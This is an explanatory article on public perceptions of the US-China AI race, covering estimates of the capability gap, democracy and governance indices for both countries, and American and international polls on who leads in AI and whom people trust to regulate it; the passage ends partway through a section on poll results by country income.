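# Public perceptions of the AI race between the United States and China

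## What is the AI race, and how is opinion about it measured?

The AI race is the idea that the United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. Politicians, company heads and journalists in many countries use the phrase, though analysts dispute whether China is racing. The idea is older than the current boom, but it reached a much wider public in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese company, released a model that rivalled the best American ones and said that training it had cost just $6 million. Nvidia, which designs the most sought-after AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, according to *China's AI runs on American chips* by 80,000 Hours.

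Beliefs about the race matter for policy mainly through the "race argument", the claim that the United States must not slow or restrict AI because China would then take the lead. Whether a person finds this argument convincing depends on who they think is ahead, which government they would rather see have the technology, and whether they expect the other side to keep an agreement. Only beliefs about who is ahead can be compared with measurements, and even then the answer depends on what people think the race is about.

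### Four contests under one name

People most often use "the AI race" to mean a contest to build the best models, which the United States leads. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single capability score, found that every top-scoring model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. But China leads in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the strongest open-weight model in December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, well ahead of the best American one, Amazon's Ergo.

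Others mean economic use, where the measures disagree. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers can send work to hundreds of models, Chinese companies' models handled 73% of the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in the week to December 3, 2026, against 19% for American ones. UA.News, in *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026), took those figures from CNBC, together with one from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that shows American models ahead, with 81% of app downloads in the third quarter. The American lead is larger in revenue, with China's six leading AI companies together earning about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours.

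Most observers believe that China is better at using AI across its economy. A *Foreign Affairs* essay, summarized by Minval Politika, disputes this. American firms use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese firms, and small Chinese hospitals that tried to adopt DeepSeek's model lacked the information systems to supply it with data.

A third meaning is military advantage, which includes the ability to attack computer networks. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American governments' AI testing bodies had Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, try to break into a simulated corporate network. The task has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms,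 so the results overstate how well every model would do against a defended network. Armed forces also need machines in quantity, and China may lead there. Stanford University's AI Index has China ahead in robots, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). Neither finding establishes which country would fight better with AI.

Finally, some people mean a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Observers who try to predict the winner usually compare the two countries' resources. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, while China generates about twice as much electricity. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that the electricity counts for little at present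 because China lacks the advanced chips to use it for AI. In Qian's view, people often hear that China is strong in talent, data, power or cheap open models and conclude that it is winning "the race", even though most of these strengths have little effect on who will have the best model next year.

### The gap at the end of 2026

On December 3, 2026, the highest-scoring model available to the public was Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic. It is a closed model, which means customers can use it only through services that its maker controls. Raschka measured how many days China was behind that frontier. He took Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on an index designed for comparing models across years, then found the first day on which a public closed model had scored as high, which was 93 days before December 3. For Amazon's Ergo, the gap was 177 days. Kimi was only 64 days behind when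 its weights were released on November 4, and the gap grows by one day every day until somebody releases a better open model.

Most other estimates of the lag are longer. In Epoch AI's data, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months between the best open-weight and the best closed models in the first months of 2026. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI (2026), the American testing body, judged its overall ability similar to that of an OpenAI model from December 2025.

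The lag also varies with the test. When Epoch AI tested how well models reason about photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled, open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months, compared with four months on its general score.

Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October 2026, with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. That estimate predates Kimi K3.1 Pro and may already be slightly out of date. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a gap of four to seven months for models from earlier in the year, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

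Estimates of the gap also use different units. In October 2026, the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the best Chinese models were within about 3% of their American rivals, the smallest gap on record. In April, Caixin Global had reported a gap of 2.7%, based on Stanford's index. "Three percent behind" and "six months behind" leave very different impressions. The percentage is less informative because it depends on how the index-maker built the scale. On Raschka's index, for example, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 368, a difference of 8%.

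All these comparisons start from public releases, which probably makes the American lead look smaller than it is. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their strongest models in-house for months, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead to account for this. The same article estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not closely follow American progress. Much of the benefit of following comes from distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. American companies have begun to block distillation, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap may widen to as much as nine months.

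So the estimates differ by a factor of three or so, but none of them puts China in front on the best models.

### The two political systems

American voters choose a president every four years through state-by-state contests for the Electoral College, and nobody may be elected president more than twice. They elect Congress separately. The House of Representatives can impeach a president, and the Senate can then remove him by a two-thirds vote, though it never has. Federal judges serve for life and can strike down laws and presidential orders. The Constitution bars the government from censoring the press in nearly all circumstances. Companies may criticise, lobby and sue the government, but they must obey its laws, including export controls that limit sales of advanced AI chips to China.

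China is a party-state, in which the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) directs the state and the courts. Every five years a party congress elects a Central Committee, which elects the general secretary, but senior leaders settle the outcome beforehand. Xi Jinping has held the post since 2012. Citizens vote directly only for the lowest tiers of local congresses, so they cannot vote him out, and in practice only other senior party figures could remove him. Courts settle commercial disputes and hear some suits against officials, but they cannot overturn a national law. Party officials tell the main media what to report. Private companies compete fiercely, but they must accept party branches on their premises, assist state intelligence work and keep their chatbots within official limits on speech. Experts score both countries on democracy and on governance quality, meaning how well a government does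 its work, and a country can do better on one than on the other.

### Whose opinion?

"Americans think China is winning" might describe a poll, newspaper columns or the White House, and writers on the AI race often confuse the three.

Pollsters sample the general public. Many respondents have never compared an American AI model with a Chinese one, and their answers may reflect a general feeling about either country more than any view about AI. Specialists and commentators probably know more, but they volunteer their opinions rather than being sampled at random, and a confident essay can be widely read whether or not other specialists agree with it. For example, Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister and a China scholar, said in October that China was many steps ahead in applying AI to the real economy. This is one informed person's judgement, and the *Foreign Affairs* essay contradicts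 it.

Officials' statements need to be treated separately from public opinion because officials make them as part of their job. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race", and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Such remarks show what a government wants others to believe, and often what it will do, but not what citizens think. This is especially true in China, where an article in a state-owned newspaper shows the official line but almost nothing about what people in Chengdu or Harbin think.

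### How to read a poll

Pollsters question a sample of people to estimate what the whole population thinks. Results vary by chance from one sample to the next, and the margin of error expresses how much. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the usual margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Suppose that 1,000 people answer and half say the United States is ahead. The margin is then 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or about 3 percentage points, so the poll is compatible with a true figure from 47% to 53%. If the poll were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 samples would give a figure within 3 points of the true one.

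The margin of error is larger for small groups, at about 6 points among 250 respondents under thirty. It is also larger for a lead than for a single answer, because a sample with too many people of one opinion tends to have too few of the other. If 40% of the 1,000 respondents name the United States and 36% name China, the margin on each answer is about 3 points, but the margin on the 4-point lead is about 5.4 points, so the poll does not establish which country more people would name.

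The formula also assumes random selection. A probability panel comes close, because the pollster recruits members by drawing addresses or telephone numbers at random. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, who are often paid a little for each survey. The pollster then gives more weight to the answers of under-represented groups until the sample resembles the population in traits such as age and education. This can work well, but it fails when volunteers differ from everyone else in some way the weights do not cover, and people who enjoy online surveys may well differ in how they feel about AI. Pollsters often print a margin of error for opt-in samples too, but it is valid only if the weighting has worked. On any kind of panel, the margin leaves out errors caused by misleading questions or by respondents who hide their views.

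How a poll handles "not sure" answers matters a great deal on a subject that few people follow. If 30% say the United States leads, 25% say China and 45% are not sure, a headline writer who leaves out the unsure can report that 55% of those with an opinion pick the United States, which sounds like a national majority. A pollster who doesn't offer the option will push many of the 45% to guess. Two polls of the same opinions can differ by 20 points for this reason alone.

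It also helps to know who paid for a survey and who was asked. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, based a 2026 report on open models partly on a survey of roughly 1,400 developers. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its own technology chief described the report as partly advocacy, as Tom's Hardware notes in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a reason to read the full questionnaire before the press release. The survey also covers developers' views rather than the general public's.

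The wording, or framing, of a question can affect poll results as much as the choice of sample. Adding "even if China takes the lead" to the question "Should the government slow down AI development?" gives respondents an argument they may never have considered. Researchers can measure the effect with a survey experiment, in which randomly chosen groups see different versions of a question. Any difference in answers larger than chance would produce must then come from the wording. Even the plain question "Which country is ahead in AI?" has a framing problem, because one respondent may think of chatbots, another of factory robots and a third of missiles, while the pollster counts all three answers as opinions about the same thing.

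## How do expert measures rate the two systems of government?

People who would rather see one government than the other control powerful AI often give its political system as their reason. Some mean regime type, which is how rulers gain and lose power and who can restrain them while they hold it. Others mean governance quality, which is how well officials do their work. A government can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, it might build railways on time and keep the streets safe but jail its critics, or hold honest elections but take ten years to approve a bridge.

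Worldwide, the two tend to go together, partly because good regulation may depend on impartial courts. But the link is loose, and China is one of the clearest exceptions. Four organisations publish the best-known scores, and all rely heavily on human judgement.

### Who gives the scores

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project with its institute in Gothenburg, Sweden, draws on more than 4,200 country experts, most of whom hold doctorates. Usually at least five of them rate each item, such as how hard the government tries to censor the media. A statistical model then corrects for experts who mark more harshly than their colleagues. From the results, V-Dem calculates an electoral score *E*, covering elections, free expression and the freedom to organise, and a liberal score *L*, covering how far courts, the legislature and the law restrain the executive. Its Liberal Democracy Index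 combines them:

0.25*E*^1.585 + 0.25*L* + 0.5(*E*^1.585 × *L*)

The last term multiplies the two scores, so good courts add little to a country's index score if it has no free elections. In 2025 the United States had an *E* of 0.74 and an *L* of 0.75, which gives an index score of 0.57. China had an *E* of 0.07 and an *L* of 0.14, which gives 0.04.

The American score was 0.85 before Donald Trump's first term, 0.73 at the end of it and 0.75 in 2024. The drop of 0.18 in 2025 is the largest in V-Dem's record for the country, which goes back to 1789. V-Dem puts the 2025 score between 0.51 and 0.62, with 68% credibility, so even the high estimate is far below the 2024 score. Experts marked the country down most for Congress's oversight of the president, and the score for legislative constraints fell from 0.86 to 0.61. Election scores did not change, because V-Dem rates elections only in the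 years they take place and the 2025 figures carry over the ratings of the 2024 election. The midterms of November 2026 will first count in the next edition.

After this fall, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) reclassified the United States from a liberal democracy to an electoral democracy, a category below the one it had held for more than 50 years. China is a closed autocracy, the lowest of the four categories, in which citizens cannot choose the chief executive or the legislature in multiparty elections. In a commentary in the same report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the boundaries between categories arbitrary. A liberal democracy needs, among other things, an *L* above 0.8, but crossing that threshold marks no particular change in a country, so the size of the fall is better evidence than the new category.

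Freedom House, a Washington nonprofit that for many years received most of its money from the American government, uses a smaller group of raters. Outside analysts score each country from news reports, local contacts and their own research. Advisers and regional specialists then challenge the scores until the group reaches a consensus, according to the Global Democracy Coalition's *Freedom in the World Report 2026* (2026). Political rights count for 40 points and civil liberties for 60. In Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), the United States has 81 points, down from 84 a year earlier and 90 a decade earlier. That is its lowest score since the 100-point scale began in 2002, though Freedom House still rates it "Free". China had 9 points in the 2025 edition, down from 16 in the 2016 edition. Its political rights score is below zero because Freedom House deducts points from governments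 that deliberately change the ethnic make-up of a region.

The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators combine 35 outside sources (14 surveys of households or firms and 21 expert assessments) into separate scores for six aspects of governance. Sources that agree with the others get more weight, according to the World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Bank does not merge the six scores into one because it considers a single number too broad to interpret. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) revised the method in December 2025 and recalculated every score back to 1996, so figures from older editions no longer match.

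Two of the six aspects are most relevant here. "Voice and accountability" covers citizens' part in choosing their government and holding it to account, so it is close to a measure of regime type. "Government effectiveness" covers public services, the civil service and the quality of policy. Scores run from roughly −2.5 to 2.5. The figures in the table below come from HistorySaid, a website that republishes the Bank's data. The website dates the latest figures to 2025, but the revised series ended in 2024, so the year is uncertain.

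The World Justice Project, an American nonprofit, surveys ordinary households as well as lawyers and other specialists about their experience of the law. Its index has eight parts, from corruption to criminal justice. The World Justice Project (2025) ranked the United States 27th and China 92nd of 143 countries.

| Measure | United States | China | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, liberal democracy, 2025 (0 to 1) | 0.57 (51st of 179) | 0.04 (171st) | US down from 0.85 in 2016; China not significantly changed since 2015 |
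| Freedom House (0 to 100) | 81 (2026 edition) | 9 (2025 edition) | US down from 90 and China from 16 in the 2016 edition |
| World Bank, voice and accountability, from HistorySaid | 0.85 | −1.49 | US down 3% in the latest year; China up from −1.66 in 2020 |
| World Bank, government effectiveness, from HistorySaid | 1.10 | 0.68 | US down 9% in the latest year; China up from 0.42 in 2015 |
| World Justice Project, rule of law, 2025 (rank of 143) | 27th | 92nd | US score for constraints on government down 15% from 2016 to 2023; China's overall score up 0.8% in the latest year |

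### Where the scores disagree

The United States scores higher than China in every row, but the size of the gap varies widely. It is 2.34 points on voice and accountability but only 0.42 on government effectiveness, which may be too small to show a real difference. The World Bank advises readers to ignore a difference between two countries when their margins of error overlap. The margins for government effectiveness would overlap if each were more than 0.21, and in past editions the margins for large countries were usually wider than that.

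China also scores higher than several democracies on effectiveness. In HistorySaid's *G20* list, it is ahead of Italy (0.60) and India (0.59), and far ahead of South Africa (−0.42) and Brazil (−0.76). All four hold competitive national elections, and China does not. So people who call the Chinese government undemocratic and people who call it competent can both be right.

The rule of law index mixes the two ideas, which makes it easy to misread. In *China's governance better than WJP Rule of Law Index suggests*, an opinion piece on a state-owned newspaper's website, Ho (2025) asks why China should rank below Vietnam, India and Ukraine. Part of the answer is that the index scores constraints on government, open government and fundamental rights separately, and a capable state with few limits on it will do badly on all three. Ho defines good governance as an absence of abuse of power, the rule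 of law and public order, and an effective government. He is entitled to choose different criteria, but it is hard to see how anyone could establish an absence of abuse of power in a country where courts and newspapers answer to the ruling party.

American results are uneven as well. The United States ranks 20th on open government and 42nd on fundamental rights. It ranks 112th of 143 countries on whether people can find and afford help in a civil dispute, more than 40 places lower than in 2015, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *U.S. drops to 112th out of 143 countries* (2025).

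### Is the democratic decline real?

Every number in the table depends on what raters believe, so a change in the raters could look like a change in the world. The most discussed version of this criticism comes from two American political scientists, Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*. V-Dem's model can correct for an expert who is always harsh, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time. Suppose that news coverage of threats to democracy increases and every expert becomes a little gloomier. Then:

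change in average score = real change + change in shared bias

The model cannot separate the two terms. Adding more experts doesn't help either, because they all read the same news.

Little and Meng therefore looked for facts that need little judgement. They reasoned that if rulers around the world were dismantling democracy, ruling parties should be losing fewer elections. They found that ruling parties had lost at a roughly constant rate since the late 1990s, and that winners' vote shares had fallen slightly. They also looked at 234 cases between 2000 and 2018 in which a leader reached a term limit. Leaders made a serious attempt to stay on in 60 of them and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend over the period. Only the evidence on the press was mixed. Governments jailed more journalists after about 2000, but murders of journalists declined from about 2008.

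V-Dem researchers replied that they had tested for growing pessimism among their experts and found no evidence of it. They also argued that "objective" data contain hidden judgements. Little and Meng concede this only in a small way, since it is sometimes unclear whether the winner of an election was the ruling party's candidate. A more serious weakness is that Little and Meng's measures mostly concern elections, so a leader who took over the courts and broadcasters but left voting alone would barely affect them. Little and Meng accept that this may be happening, but think those who assert it should have to prove it.

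Little and Meng suggested that many raters live in the United States and hear the same alarmed commentary. Gorokhovskaia (2024) replied for Freedom House, in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, that this does not describe most of its analysts. At V-Dem, 61% of the experts were born in or live in the main country they rate.

In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel and colleagues used observable facts to predict the scores that experts would give. They found at most a modest decline in the average level of democracy, and Freedom House's scores fitted the recent facts worst. By the end of the exchange, the two sides agreed on most of the facts. *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024) says the remaining dispute is about causes, and allows that experts may have become more pessimistic while objective measures also miss something real.

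Much of the alarm about a global decline in democracy also depends on how countries are weighted. In their report, Nord and colleagues weight countries by population and conclude that democracy has fallen to its 1978 level, but weighting countries equally puts it at its 1995 level. The four principal investigators prefer equal weights and call some of the report's conclusions overstated. From 2024 to 2025, the average liberal democracy score fell only from 0.374 to 0.372, and 175 of 179 countries showed no statistically significant change.

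This dispute has little effect on the comparison between the United States and China, because it concerns movements of a few hundredths of a point in a world average, and the two countries are 0.53 apart. Objective measures would also put China near the bottom, because it does not hold elections that its ruling party could lose.

The American decline in 2025 is more open to doubt. Little and Meng's data end before it, so their findings can't show whether it is real. American academics lean strongly towards the Democrats, and some of V-Dem's experts may have let their dislike of Trump affect their ratings. But dislike alone would probably have lowered all the ratings, and the experts left those for freedom of association and the right to vote almost unchanged. Some of what they reacted to is also on the public record. Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws,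 most of them minor. He also dismissed inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside their own agencies, at 17 or more agencies. The size of the decline is the weakest part of the finding, because V-Dem cut the country's score by almost a quarter in a year, while Freedom House cut its score by only 3 points, from 84 to 81.

### Rating a closed country

Outsiders can easily see that China has no multiparty elections, and V-Dem's experts hardly differ on its electoral score. It is much harder to find out how often officials take bribes, how a ministry reaches a decision or what happens in a local police station. Chinese censorship removes much of the evidence researchers would use elsewhere.

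The World Bank warns that survey respondents may hold back on sensitive questions about government, and that this affects expert assessments less. In China, holding back would tend to make the government look better than it is. Foreign experts could err the other way if they know the country mainly through critical news reports. Nobody knows which error is larger, so there is less reason to trust China's scores on corruption and effectiveness than its scores on democracy.

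Agreement between the indices is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Freedom House and the World Justice Project are both among the World Bank's 35 sources. The Bank gives more weight to sources that agree, so a mistake shared by many of them would gain influence. To limit this problem, the Bank excludes expert assessments that openly build on other indices, but the remaining experts may still have read the same articles.

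### The case for Chinese governance

Some scholars think these indices measure the wrong thing. Daniel A. Bell, a Canadian political theorist who has taught in China for much of his career, made the best-known argument of this kind in *The China Model* (2015). Bell defends "political meritocracy", the idea that a country should select its leaders for ability and virtue. He thinks voters are poor judges of both, often know little about policy, and have little reason to consider people who cannot vote, such as foreigners and future generations.

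In Bell's ideal system, villages hold elections, the middle levels of government experiment with policies, and top leaders are chosen by examination and past performance. Xi Jinping held senior posts in Fujian, Zhejiang and Shanghai, two of which have more people than most European countries, before he joined the national leadership, whereas Trump had never held public office before he became president. Bell concedes that China falls well short of the ideal, and he considers corruption a grave threat to it.

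Researchers have tested whether China promotes its most able officials. Li and Zhou, in *Political Turnover and Economic Performance* (2005), found that provincial leaders were more likely to be promoted when their economies grew faster. Shih, Adolph and Liu, in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012), found that rank within the Central Committee depended on education and ties to top leaders, not on growth. Landry, Lü and Duan, in *Does Performance Matter?* (2018), offered a way to reconcile these findings, arguing that economic results count for more in the promotion of lower officials and political connections for more near the top. If they are right, promotion is least meritocratic among the officials who make the most important decisions.

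A simpler defence of China's system is that a government earns the right to rule by its results, however its leaders are chosen. The World Bank estimates that close to 800 million people in China escaped extreme poverty in about four decades. Defenders also point to surveys in which most Chinese citizens say they are satisfied with the central government, though it is uncertain how far those answers can be trusted.

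The results are real, but they don't show that one-party rule produced them. China started from deep poverty, for which the party was partly responsible. South Korea and Taiwan also grew very fast under authoritarian governments, then became democracies and kept getting richer. Justifying its rule by results is also risky for the party, because a long slump would undermine its claim to rule, while an elected government can lose office without the whole system losing legitimacy.

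### Errors, succession and removal

Critics of the Chinese system worry more about its worst cases than its average performance. Officials whose careers depend on their superiors have reason to hide bad news, and there is no free press or opposition party to report it. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign of forced industrialisation and collective farming, local officials exaggerated their harvests, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. That was more than sixty years ago under a very different leadership. A milder and more recent example is the one-child policy, which the government kept until 2015 even though fertility had fallen below the replacement level in the early 1990s.

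Defenders of China's system can point out that the party also corrects mistakes. It abandoned Mao's economic policies within a few years of his death, and it often tries a reform in one city before extending it to the country. Democracies persist in mistakes too, but in China a correction has to wait until the leadership wants one.

Succession is a second weakness, and it has grown since Bell wrote. After Mao, party leaders tried to prevent another ruler for life by limiting the presidency to two terms and retiring senior figures at around 68. The legislature abolished the term limit in 2018, and in 2022 Xi began a third term as party leader, aged 69, with no designated successor. A system that chooses leaders for merit still needs a rule for when they must leave, because an able leader may become a poor one with age.

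The philosopher Karl Popper thought the main point of democracy was to let people remove bad rulers without bloodshed. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued that people should ask how to do this instead of asking who ought to rule. Elections do it imperfectly but often. In the 2000s, ruling parties lost about a third of elections worldwide, according to research that Little and Meng cite.

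China has removed leaders without a civil war. Senior party figures forced out two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989, but citizens had no say in either decision. Zhao lost his post because he opposed using the army against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, and he spent the rest of his life under house arrest. Bell recognized that citizens' lack of a say was a problem and suggested that the party ask them to endorse its system in a referendum, but it has never held one.

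## Whom does the world think is ahead, and whom does it trust?

Pollsters have asked people which country is ahead in AI and which they trust to regulate it, and the two answers often differ. Many Americans think China leads in AI, but few of them trust it to regulate the technology.

### Two American answers

In the last week of June 2026, Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, asked 3,488 American adults whether the United States or China was more advanced in developing AI. Three times as many chose China as chose the United States, a lead of 24 percentage points (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). That lead is far too large to be chance in a sample of this size, which Pew drew from a probability panel.

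| Group | US more advanced | About equal | China more advanced | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 12% | 18% | 36% | 33% |
| Men | 18% | 22% | 31% | 29% |
| Women | 7% | 14% | 41% | 37% |
| Republicans and leaners | 17% | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Democrats and leaners | 9% | 16% | 43% | 32% |
| Use AI chatbots | 16% | 20% | 36% | 28% |
| Do not use AI chatbots | 9% | 16% | 36% | 38% |

China's lead was 34 points among women and among Democrats, and 13 points among men and among Republicans. Chatbot users were less often unsure than non-users, but just as likely to name China.

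A week before Pew began its survey, the London research firm Public First published a poll with nearly the opposite result. Among its American respondents, 51% put the United States ahead and 24% put China ahead (Chen, 2026, *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*). The other 25% answered "don't know" (Wilkins, *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI*).

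Part of the difference comes from the answer options. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) has four: the United States is more advanced than China, China is more advanced than the United States, the two are "about equally advanced", and "not sure". Public First apparently had no "equal" option, since its three American figures add up to 100%. Respondents who thought the two countries were about equal would have had to pick one or say they didn't know.

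The lack of an "equal" option in the Public First poll can't be the whole explanation. Even if all 18% who told Pew "equal" had chosen the United States, along with another 8% to account for Pew's larger unsure share, the American figure would have risen from 12% to only 38%, 13 points short of Public First's 51%. China's share was also 12 points lower in the Public First poll, and removing the "equal" option gives nobody a reason to stop choosing China.

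The wording of the questions probably matters too. Pew asked which country was "more advanced" in "developing" AI. Public First offered "China is leading" as one answer, and journalists have paraphrased its question differently. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a question about "capability and innovation", while *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026), a Politico article, refers to the "dominant AI superpower". A country can lead by having the richest companies or the best-known products, and Americans see evidence every day that theirs does, because ChatGPT and Google are American. "More advanced" may instead bring to mind technology in general, including the Chinese robots and electric cars that people have seen in videos. This is a guess, but a survey experiment could test it.

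The samples may also differ, but having too many men, Republicans or chatbot users would not be enough to produce 51%. Public First usually polls online volunteers, who probably use AI more than average. Yet only 16% of the chatbot users in Pew's survey put the United States ahead, and no group in the table goes above 18%.

Two older polls are closer to Pew's result. In 2025, Gallup asked Americans how their country was doing in AI compared with other countries in general, and 12% said it was moving ahead, 22% falling behind and 34% keeping pace, while 32% were unsure (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*).

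The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,500 Americans online in late 2025 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. When asked in which dimensions of power China had the advantage, 63% chose technology (Chivvis, Wertheim and Schmitter-Emerson, 2026, *What Americans Think About American Power Today*). The question prompts people to think of Chinese strengths, which probably raised the figure. Still, YouGov's respondents are volunteers too, so volunteers do not always favour the United States.

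Pew's result deserves more weight than Public First's, because Pew selected its panel at random and published the full question, and because the Gallup and Carnegie polls support it. But the gap between 12% and 51% suggests that most Americans don't hold these opinions firmly, since people with firm views would probably have answered both questions in much the same way.

Americans who name their own country are right if the question is who builds the best models, since every estimate of the gap puts American companies months ahead. Those who name China have a better case if they were thinking of open-weight models or factory robots. Public opinion may reflect a real narrowing in test scores, as Constantin argues, but American companies still lead.

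Women and Democrats are more inclined to rate China highly on both AI and power in general, so some of these answers probably reflect a general impression of the two countries. In the Carnegie poll, 71% of women and 58% of men thought China was at least as powerful as the United States. Most Democrats (71%) saw their country as one of several leading powers, while most Republicans (61%) saw it as the single most powerful.

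### How much do Americans mind?

In Pew's June survey, 43% said that it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Another 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% said that it was not too important or not important at all. Age made the largest difference:

| Age | Extremely or very important | Somewhat | Not too or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
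| 18–29 | 26% | 37% | 36% |
| 30–49 | 37% | 35% | 25% |
| 50–64 | 51% | 33% | 16% |
| 65 and over | 56% | 30% | 11% |

Republicans (54%) were much more likely than Democrats (34%) to call American leadership extremely or very important, as were men (50%) compared with women (36%). Republicans and men are also the least likely to think that the country has lost its lead. Graduates (50%) were more likely than people without a degree (39%) to call leadership important.

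Vigers and Lall report that 79% of Americans in Gallup's survey consider it important for their country to have more advanced AI than others. Pew's figure of 43% leaves out people who answered "somewhat important", and including them raises it to 77%, close to Gallup's. The gap between 79% and 43% therefore comes mostly from how strong a preference has to be before it is counted.

The Carnegie poll gives some idea of what people think is at stake, though it asked about overall power and influence, not AI. In the poll, 47% of respondents said that China had already overtaken the United States or would do so within five years, and 26% said that it never would. Yet 62% thought that their own lives would be no worse if it happened, and only 14% expected their lives to become much worse. The young were again the least worried, with 27% of those under 30 expecting their lives to get worse, compared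 with 52% of those aged 65 or over. Chivvis and colleagues doubt that the public would make large sacrifices to stay ahead of China. This is a reasonable inference, but the poll did not ask about any specific sacrifice.

In Gallup's survey, just 15% of Americans were confident that their country would have the most advanced AI in ten years, whereas in 1965 nearly half thought it was ahead of the Soviet Union in space, according to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025). The AI question called for a confident forecast a decade ahead and covered every country, while the space question was about the present and a single rival. Someone could easily think the United States is ahead today and be unsure about 2035.

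Gallup's 12% for "moving ahead" is more comparable to the 1965 result because both questions were about the present, but Gallup's respondents could also choose "keeping pace", and a third did. Americans are probably less confident than they were in 1965, but it is unclear by how much. Their confidence seems to depend little on which country is actually ahead. By 1965, the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite, put the first person into orbit and carried out the first spacewalk, while in 2025 American companies had the best AI models.

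### Which country do people elsewhere put ahead?

Public First questioned more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, an average of about 1,200 in each. GZERO Media (2026) lists the countries as Brazil, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, Poland, Singapore, South Africa, the United States and Vietnam. More people put the United States ahead than China in only four: Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States itself. China came first in the other 11, several of which are close American allies.

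| Country | US ahead | China ahead | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 51% | 24% | 25% |
| Mexico | 36% | 49% | 15% |
| Canada | 27% | 40% | 33% |
| France | 27% | 40% | 33% |
| Britain | 26% | 44% | 30% |

The last column is 100% minus the other two, and probably consists of people who said "don't know". In Germany, 23% put the United States ahead, the lowest share in the poll.

Constantin writes that "a clear majority" in each of the 11 countries believes China is ahead. This is wrong for Mexico, Canada, France and Britain, where China was the most common answer but fewer than half of respondents chose it. Wilkins makes a similar mistake when he treats the 49% of Americans who did not choose the United States as "down on" its abilities, even though half of that group said they did not know.

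The results are still striking, given that the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. One possible reason is that China's progress gets more news coverage than the continuing American lead. DeepSeek's release in 2025 made front pages around the world, while few people outside the industry follow test scores. Another is that many people outside the United States have become less willing to give it credit. Donald Trump said in the week before the poll came out that "we are leading China by a lot", but his saying so may not persuade people in Canada or Germany.

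### Whom do people trust to regulate AI?

Pew has asked separately how much trust people have in the United States, China, the European Union and their own country "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". People can answer a lot, some, not too much, none at all or not sure, and Pew counts the first two as trust.

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that across 25 countries Pew surveyed in spring 2025, a median of 53% of people trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. (The median is the middle figure when the countries are ranked.) A year later, Pew surveyed 13,696 people in 12 other places, and the order was reversed. A median of 43% trusted China, 35% the United States and 34% the EU (Pew Research Center, 2026).

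No country took part in both surveys, so the 16-point difference for China and the 19-point difference for the EU do not show that China gained trust in a year or that the EU lost it. The 2025 survey covered ten European countries as well as the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, while the 2026 survey covered none of these and consisted mostly of middle-income countries in Asia and Latin America. *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, is accurate about the 12 places surveyed in 2026, but its headline could easily give readers the impression of a worldwide result.

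Splitting the 2025 countries by income shows how much the choice of countries matters:

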